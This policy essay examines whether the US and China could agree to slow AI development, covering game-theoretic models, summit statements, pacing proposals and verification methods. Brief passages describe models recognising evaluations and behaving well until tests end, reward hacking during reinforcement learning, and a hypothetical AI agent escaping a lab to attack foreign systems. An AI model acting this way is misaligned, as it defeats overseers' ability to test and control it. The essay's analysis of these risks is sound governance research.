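The last column falls below 1.0 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. From then on, each country would rather race than stay in the agreement. At month 24, the visible gap between the two countries still hasn't changed and inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would want to stay in.

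If monitoring costs half as much, an agreement can last at least until month 31.8. By then, a country that cheated could not catch up before the 36-month pause ended, so the agreement would not collapse at that date. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. Slow responses also make an agreement unworkable much sooner. If the leader takes one month to restart after a finding, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it takes two months, the date moves to month 10.9.

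These dates show only when an agreement could hold. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries accept monitoring, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too. Monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, any doubt about the other side makes racing the better choice. With more monitoring, a country can tolerate more doubt and still do better by complying. If the countries spent the most they would be willing to spend on monitoring at the start, each would need only about 36% confidence that the other would comply, but the agreement would leave them no better off.

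In the main example, the follower also has little compute. If its own research runs at about a quarter of the leader's speed, which fits IFP's estimate of Chinese compute better, the last date an agreement could work is month 8. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start unless monitoring became cheaper. Two countries with equal compute and equal models could hold an agreement until about month 12 if a breakout needed a 12-month lead to be decisive. If a six-month lead were enough, they couldn't start one.

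The date also depends on how well each country expects to do if the agreement fails. Gan assumes that each would get half the control in a contested race. If the leader expects 55%, the date falls to month 10.8, and at 60% to month 2.9. If the leader expects only 45%, the agreement can last longer, until month 25.7. A follower that expects less than half has less to gain from cooperating, so it is more tempted to break out. This is a second reason to doubt that the largest possible American lead would make China easier to bargain with, although a lead in compute does give the United States more time in which it could respond.

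Some terms can also make an agreement last longer. Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe during a joint pause would fall by about a third if the follower had to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors could confirm it. Cooperation would then be worth more to both countries, and the agreement could last until month 25.5.

Gan assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the frozen frontier. A temporary lead might be worth much less, which would make breaking out of the agreement less tempting than it is in Gan's game.

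### What have Washington and Beijing said?

Both models assume governments that would consider stopping, but President Trump has said that he won't. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, he dismissed the calls to slow down and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. He accepted that there could be guardrails but thought "negative forces" were exaggerating the issue, according to *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet. A day later he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

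The Chinese reply that drew the most attention was *Targeting China's AI*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused him of wanting to choke off China first and negotiate afterwards. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder, saying on 14 September that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

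Guo moved closer to the companies' position the next day. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him calling for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and saying that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone. He wanted the United Nations to take the main role and mentioned that the Chinese authorities had just updated their framework for AI safety risks, but he did not offer to slow development.

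The two presidents met in Washington on 24 September. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi then said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries.

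The summit did produce a small agreement on AI. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI passage. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry announced the same dialogue and channel as part of an eight-point consensus and said it respected the American wording.

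Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had met his Chinese counterpart in New York earlier that week, said the United States had proposed the channel as a "notification mechanism". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had predicted a hotline, and told the Los Angeles Times that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. The two governments set no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

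A hotline could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese systems, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But a hotline carries only what each government chooses to report, so it would not uncover a secret training run. A country can also use one without slowing its AI development.

Trump also rejected the openness that a stronger agreement would need. At the end of the summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than the estimates of three to nine months. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. In Gan's game, both the leader and the follower have to accept monitoring, because either could gain by cheating.

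The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the promised November exchange. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi also said that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks, according to a Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

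That understanding limits how armies use AI and leaves both countries free to develop it as fast as they like. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

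So far the two governments have behaved as though they were in the Preemption world. They talk, and they have agreed on measures that slow neither of them down. Xi's remarks may mean that China would consider more, but Trump has ruled out the kind of offer that would test this.

### What would move either state?

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are slowly growing more afraid of losing control, which makes a moratorium more plausible. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is reasonable evidence that concern spread, but much of it comes from scientists and the public, and the American executive order they mention was President Biden's. The model depends on how the people in power see the danger, and Trump's remarks suggest that the White House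 can become less worried after an election. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party facing a four-year electoral cycle may put short-term decisions ahead of the national interest.

Greater fear of a race doesn't always help sustain an agreement, either. In Gan's main example, raising the danger of a race from 40% to 50% would make the agreement more valuable and let it last until about month 28 instead of month 18.9. Above roughly 53%, however, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather let the rival go ahead than join the race. Its threat to resume racing would not be credible, so monitoring could no longer deter cheating.

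Gan finds the same problem in the takeoff scenario, where the risks are much higher. If a race carries an 80% risk at the start of the pause, the threat is not believable until six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, so an agreement could work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once at the usual monitoring cost.

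An agreement could last longer if states valued strategic control less. If control were worth 3 instead of 4 in Gan's formulas, the agreement could last until about month 30. If it were worth 2, a successful breakout would be worth 1.6, the same as a joint pause, and no one would gain by cheating. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds also fall as the winner's advantage shrinks. A state might value control less if it expected to share the benefits of a rival's AI, or if it doubted that a lead of several months would be decisive.

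Officials on both sides are giving each other more reason to value a lead in AI. Bessent says American companies need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, warned in September of "hostile forces" using AI against China's political system, and of foreign models that can find weaknesses in its infrastructure, KPBS reported. Both men are describing a danger from AI that works as its owner intends. That danger gives each state a reason to get ahead, but they would have a reason to stop if they feared AI that nobody controls.

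The chip controls make the same problem harder. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that each country wants to prevent the other from controlling a technology it depends on.

The warnings about misaligned models in Amodei's essay give China a reason to hold back, but his warning that the leading country could dominate the other militarily gives it a reason to race. The Global Times acknowledged in a few lines that loss of control is a problem for all of humanity, but spent most of its editorial on the measures against China.

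## What could an agreement limit, and could anyone check it?

A call to slow AI development leaves open what should slow down and how to measure it, so two governments could both want a slower race and still have no agreement to sign. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026), who writes about AI policy, says of pacing that "no one knows what that means". He expects American politicians to try it soon anyway. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he thinks they will shut down a lab or two, or tell the chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now banned.

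Leicht distinguishes three ways to pace development: limiting inputs such as compute, requiring a company to meet safety standards before it continues, and limiting how much progress it may make in a given time. He thinks lasting pacing would combine all three in sequence. An inspector would have to see very different things to check each one.

### Limits on how a company uses its compute

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares four rules that the AI Futures Project has suggested for a frontier company. Three restrict how the company uses its chips, and the fourth restricts danger directly. The last column below gives one possible way around each rule.

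| Rule | Example | What inspectors must see | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no chips train or improve models | Run experiments as if they were customer work |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies each job | Label capability research as safety research |
| Lag on research models | Capability researchers use only models from nine months earlier | Which model the researchers use | Train the old model on the new one's answers |
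| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Argue for a lower estimate |

The two floors leave at most 5% of compute for capability research, compared with the 50% Gan assumes at full speed. By Gan's formula, this tenfold cut would slow research to about a third of its former speed. But the effect wears off as the company buys more chips. If total compute doubles every six months, 5% of the total in 20 months will equal 50% of today's.

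Leicht thinks such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game. A company can use the same model on the same chips to write software for customers or for its own researchers, so the two uses are hard to separate. Safety research is just as hard to separate from capabilities research, since work that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful. The requirement to publish the safety research helps a little, because outsiders can then judge whether it really is safety research.

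Gan also shows why a rule that only slows a company down may do little for safety. Some danger comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it grows every month. Other danger comes from each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds to the first danger without reducing the second. A pause stops the advances while it lasts, but if all compute goes to serving customers, nobody has learned anything about safety by the time the advances resume. In this model, the extra time helps when people use it for safety research. Gan therefore also considers a pause in which compute moves from capability research to safety research.

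### A ceiling on risk

Under a risk ceiling, a company slows down only as much as it must to stay within the permitted risk. The AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1% a month is strict by Gan's figures, since a full-speed takeoff period with a 75% chance of catastrophe carries an average risk of almost 8% a month. But three companies that each stayed at the ceiling for a year would together create a risk of catastrophe of about 30%.

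Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a ceiling like this and a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 more because a rival would need roughly that long to catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the last and most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a lab used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take 17.2 months. That fits into the 30 months available, but if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both limits.

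One way to keep them is for the lab to devote all its compute to safety research for some months, then develop at the original speed. The delay is less of a setback than it seems, because compute keeps growing. A lab that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which Gan can show that a version of this plan works, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

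Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan's value comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The assessors would face the same difficulty every month. A regulator can count chips, and can at least look up which model a research team uses, but it can't observe a 1% chance of something that has never happened. Two competent assessors' estimates might differ by a factor of ten. Rules on compute avoid this problem but leave the risk uncertain, because they fix when each capability arrives but not how well anyone has prepared for it.

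### Stopping when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early alternative in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or law.

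Under this scheme, nobody has to decide the right speed in advance, and a developer doesn't fall behind by reporting a dangerous model. But a developer that dislikes pausing has a reason to test less rigorously, which is an argument for the single auditor or the law. Alaga and Schuett also saw competition law as a serious obstacle, as the companies do now. The tests themselves may be getting less reliable, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects models to become still better at recognising when someone is evaluating them.

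Amodei's November outline for American legislation, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would make something like this compulsory. Frontier companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers in areas including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release, and could stop a company from passing certain capability thresholds until it had made matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds.

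He proposes no values for them, so nobody can yet say which models the rule would stop. He was more specific about which developers the rules should cover. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a framework Anthropic published in June would apply them to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

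Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, wants to ban any AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban needs a threshold as much as pacing does, and inspectors would have to recognise an uncontrollable model before anyone had finished building it.

### A waiting period before a model helps to build its successor

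Amodei's outline also includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a company trains a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help develop later models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. Amodei's proposal is a milder version of the AI Futures Project's lag on research models, with a wait of two or three months instead of nine.

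Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits, because a fixed wait matters more as the loop gets faster. If it takes a year to build a new model with the help of the last one, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by a quarter. If AI shortened that year to a month, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. However capable the models became, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Older models would continue the research during the wait, though, and nothing limits how much a single round may achieve.

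The definitions are the weak points. A company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and claim that none was "much more capable". A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the waiting period. The exemption for safety work is harder to police. If a new model spends its first weeks repairing faulty training tasks in the name of alignment, it also improves the training of its successor. An inspector would need the company's internal logs to know what the model had worked on, and would have to understand the research well enough to classify it.

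### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI wants a number that companies can compare. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model predicts three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64. The cube root of that, 1/4, is the model's typical probability for the correct token. Its perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

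Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of this number, called the log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Companies then improve its behaviour and skills in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results.

OpenAI published its models' scores on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could make a rapid series of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring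 is unlikely to keep up.

He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on the idea on 30 November. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, because even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

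Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement between labs, whereas Amodei wants a law. Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's scores because they don't have its internal code.

Nor can they compare the scores of different companies, an objection that Microsoft's AI chief made, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This is partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the second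 model's loss per token is only 0.69. Scoring per character, on text that an independent body keeps secret, would remove this difference. Scores would still depend on training data, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than one trained mostly on novels.

PYMNTS also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. That matters to a customer choosing a model, but much less to a regulator, because an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

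### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared it with a general capability score that Anthropic uses internally. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

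| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was considerably more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) noticed the same thing over a longer period. OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reasoning models arrived in that time. A perplexity limit would have registered almost none of that progress.

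Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the number. Researchers normally try to lower the loss, but a limit would give them a reason to keep it high. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks they could do this at almost no cost by adjusting the training, without making the model any weaker. For instance, a company might train the model without the kind of text the test contains.

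The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. A model that gets rewards for results may learn to earn them in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger pretrained models also get lower (better) scores on its automated tests for misalignment: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which might explain part of the improvement.

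The figures in the table are strong evidence against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses reasoning and wanted to use it with other measurements. Kaplan would track capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would add resident auditors and a delay before a new model starts work inside the company. Those measures have gaps too, since a company could keep a model's capability score low by postponing part of its training until after the test. Kaplan acknowledges that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could therefore act on loss before the company had a finished model to test. A limit that applied as soon as either loss or capability reached its threshold would be harder to evade than a limit based on only one of them.

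### What could rival states check?

An American regulator can demand a company's records, but a foreign government has to rely on what it can see from outside or negotiate permission to inspect. Amodei ranks four levels of international agreement by how hard they would be to achieve: a ban on narrow dangerous uses, testing before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and holding back AI as a whole. Ranking them by how hard they would be to check gives a somewhat different order.

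A ban on models that help to make biological weapons may be the easiest to agree on, because neither country gains much by letting terrorists have them. Each country can test the other's public models for such help, but not a model that an army keeps to itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. A ban would probably hold where countries had little wish to break it, but nobody would be sure whether other countries were complying.

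Testing before release is easier to check because releases are public. An international body could ask for the test report and repeat some of the tests. But the agreement would cover only models that companies sell or publish, while recursive self-improvement happens with models they use internally.

A limit on the speed of AI development would be harder to verify than the arms control limits the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to. In 1963 they agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The first treaty to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, restricted launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites couldn't detect when a company begins to use its newest model for research, because a data centre looks the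 same and draws about the same power whether the model is designing a successor or answering customers' questions.

The 1972 treaty also shows that parties can get around a limit on what negotiators are able to count. Both sides kept within their launcher limits but put several warheads on each missile. Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning describes the same kind of workaround.

Holding back AI altogether is surely the most politically demanding of the four, and Amodei doubts that anyone could verify it. Yet a complete halt to large training runs might be easier to inspect than a speed limit, because any such run would violate it. Inspectors would still have to find the chips, but they would not have to decide whether a model was much more capable than the last or whether research counted as safety work.

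### Counting chips and auditing data centres

People who study verification reply that inspectors don't need to see self-improvement if they can see the chips. Advanced AI chips come from very few factories, cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and work in large groups that need a lot of power. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect and monitor compute and tell training apart from serving customers. A register of who owns which chips would put an upper bound on how much research a country could do, whatever its companies said about their plans.

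In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might check what the chips were doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep enough training records to show how that snapshot came about. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the records. Others would track new chips from the factory to make sure nobody built up a secret stock. In principle, inspectors could do this without taking away a copy of the model, though the owner would have to trust the equipment.

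*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) builds a draft treaty on similar methods. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of operations used in training and track AI chips to enforce the cap. The coalition would also restrict dangerous research, which chip tracking alone can't detect because a researcher can think of a better training method without using any chips.

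Ideas like that also weaken the cap. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most laws on frontier AI assumed that progress came from larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to methods that let a model reason for longer. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed part of this in December, saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that a threshold at that level, used alone, would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵, although it thinks the change would affect its own models more than most.

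A lower threshold makes inspection harder. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 chips about a month, and a run of 10²⁵ takes 10,000 chips the same time. Satellite images and electricity records might reveal the larger cluster, but a country could more easily hide the smaller one, or spread it over several sites. Reinforcement learning also makes inspection harder, because a model in training spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, and chips doing that behave much as they do when serving customers.

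Chip counting could therefore support an agreement to stop very large training runs, and could reveal that a country was building far more capacity than it admitted. It would be much less useful for checking a 90-day wait. The methods also need time to develop, and the cost of inspection affects how long any agreement can last. Countries could start preparing without committing to a limit. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to begin work on verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical skills together.

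### Embedded evaluators

These rules depend largely on things visible only from inside a company, such as which model writes the research code, what counts as safety work, and how long a new model has been held back. An embedded evaluator with access much like an employee's might be able to see them.

Anthropic was the first to allow embedded evaluators. Six METR researchers have had access to its new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to those of staff, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will also allow them in at least some form. The legislation Amodei outlines would make them compulsory for every frontier company.

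Amodei's model is banking, where a regulator's representatives work alongside the bank's staff, as UA.News' *OpenAI та Anthropic пропонують сповільнити розвиток ШІ* (2026) explains. But as Karpf objected, bank supervisors have a legal mandate and the power to fine, and the present arrangement has neither. Anthropic invited METR in, and Amodei describes his company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Karpf's objection counts against treating these measures as a substitute for legislation, but not against the legislation Amodei proposes, under which companies could not refuse and regulators could block a model.

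The law would still have to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators. The Decoder reports that under Anthropic's June framework, a developer would hire at least one independent evaluator itself. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, and before 2008 banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing the next contract, and many of the securities turned out to be far worse than their ratings. Industry funding doesn't have to cause this problem. American national banks pay fees that fund their federal supervisor, but they can't pick their examiners or take their business elsewhere. A levy on AI companies, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would work the same way.

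Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, alleges that outside auditing would put Anthropic's friends in charge of the whole industry. It cites shared funding, personal relationships and a marriage linking the company to the AI safety movement. Sacks similarly suspects that the companies want regulatory capture. Such ties are a good reason to make evaluators disclose their interests and to stop any company from choosing who inspects its rivals, but they don't show that a particular assessment is wrong. METR, for example, publicly criticized Anthropic's August risk report, which a captive auditor would be unlikely to do.

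A company can still limit what an evaluator tells the public, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's November assessment. Some secrecy is unavoidable, partly because an evaluator who moved between companies could carry secrets from one to another. Amodei's outline, as summarized by Hot Air, would partly address this by having companies share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. The public would then have to trust the regulator, but the company could no longer decide alone who saw the evidence. Bank supervision works in much the same way, and most of what examiners find stays confidential.

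Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does say that a decision to block a model should follow a defined administrative process. That would give a company some protection against an arbitrary official, but less against an administration that wanted to favour one company over another.

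Even good access may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to get the bank to fix them. AI evaluators have a harder job. Andrew Trask's count of signatures implies that Anthropic had about 5,600 staff in July, or more than 900 for each of METR's six researchers. Leicht worries that if AI systems quickly build their own successors, even embedded evaluators will struggle to tell whether the work is safe. Evaluators can use AI to read logs and code, but they would then be relying on systems like the ones they are inspecting.

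Beijing has no more reason to trust a California nonprofit's report on Anthropic than Washington would have to trust a Chinese institute's report on Alibaba. To verify an agreement between the two countries to limit the pace of AI development, each would have to let inspectors from the other, or from a body both trusted, see how its best laboratories do research. Inspectors who could confirm that a laboratory had held back a model for 90 days would also learn a good deal about how to build one.

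## Could a pause or a moratorium leave things worse?

Critics give six main reasons why even a slowdown that governments could agree on and verify might do harm. Progress could build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. Work could move to less careful developers, and safety researchers could be left without the new models they need to study. A lasting ban could require a dangerous amount of state power, and governments might never lift it. People would also keep dying of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

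Most of these arguments are stronger against a full stop than against pacing, because models keep improving under pacing. The exception is the argument about less careful developers, which also counts against pacing, but mainly when one side holds back alone.

### Stored-up progress

A ban on training stronger models doesn't stop chipmakers from improving their chips or researchers from having ideas. When the ban ends, developers can use the better chips and new ideas all at once, and capabilities may jump. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such jumps. When each model is only slightly stronger than the last, people can find its faults and use older, well-tested models to help correct them, but after a big jump they may get only one chance to correct the new model's faults.

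Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled every 2.5 years, which would mean a 16-fold improvement over a ten-year pause. At that rate, a two-year pause would bring only about a 1.7-fold improvement. Far more of the compute that builds up during a pause would come from companies buying more chips. In Gan's models, total compute grows 16-fold in two years. By Gan's formulas, a takeoff period that would last 18 months without a pause lasts 11.2 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. The two-year pause still moves the end of the period from month 18 to about month 30, but people have much less time to react between one model and the next.

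Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train better models on them, although they would still want chips to serve customers. Regulators could also end a pause gradually by holding labs to the original 18-month path, which would take only about 3% of their compute after a two-year pause. But Belrose doubts that governments under political pressure would lift a pause so carefully.

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) made an early case for restraint. She accepts that smooth progress is probably safer, but thinks the arguments for going fast now could turn out either way. Gan's models don't settle the matter, because in them a sudden jump is no worse than a slow climb. If Belrose is right that speed itself is dangerous, a pause would probably help less than it does in Gan's models.

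Pacing holds back less progress than a pause, and Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would hold back very little. But if regulators kept development far below its possible speed for years and then suddenly abandoned the limits, capabilities could jump as they could after a pause.

### Less careful developers

Belrose expects a ban in some Western countries to push work elsewhere. Illegal labs would rent chips abroad, the researchers who care least about safety would take remote jobs with foreign developers, and other governments would invest more, hoping to leap ahead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, reducing openness and perhaps the competence of alignment work. These predictions are untested because nobody has imposed such a ban.

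The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) raised its objection about China in response to the October 2025 statement. It also warned that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). In an earlier essay against a unilateral halt, AEI cited the Soviet Union's breach of the biological weapons treaty.

Both objections concern a country that stops alone, but the statement's signers named no country and could equally have wanted a joint prohibition. The Soviet breach is weak evidence that the side that complies with a treaty loses. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and the Soviet programme never produced a decisive advantage. A lead in AI, however, could prove more useful than biological weapons that neither side dared to use.

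Grace replies that countries often hold back without a treaty. Places with very different cultures have avoided cloning people or altering their genes, although doing so might have made them more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. The comparison is imperfect, because companies can earn money from AI at every step toward a dangerous system. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and fear that the United States could provoke such a race. That is somewhat reassuring about Beijing's aims, but Chinese developers are only months behind and could reach the frontier during a long American pause whatever their government wanted.

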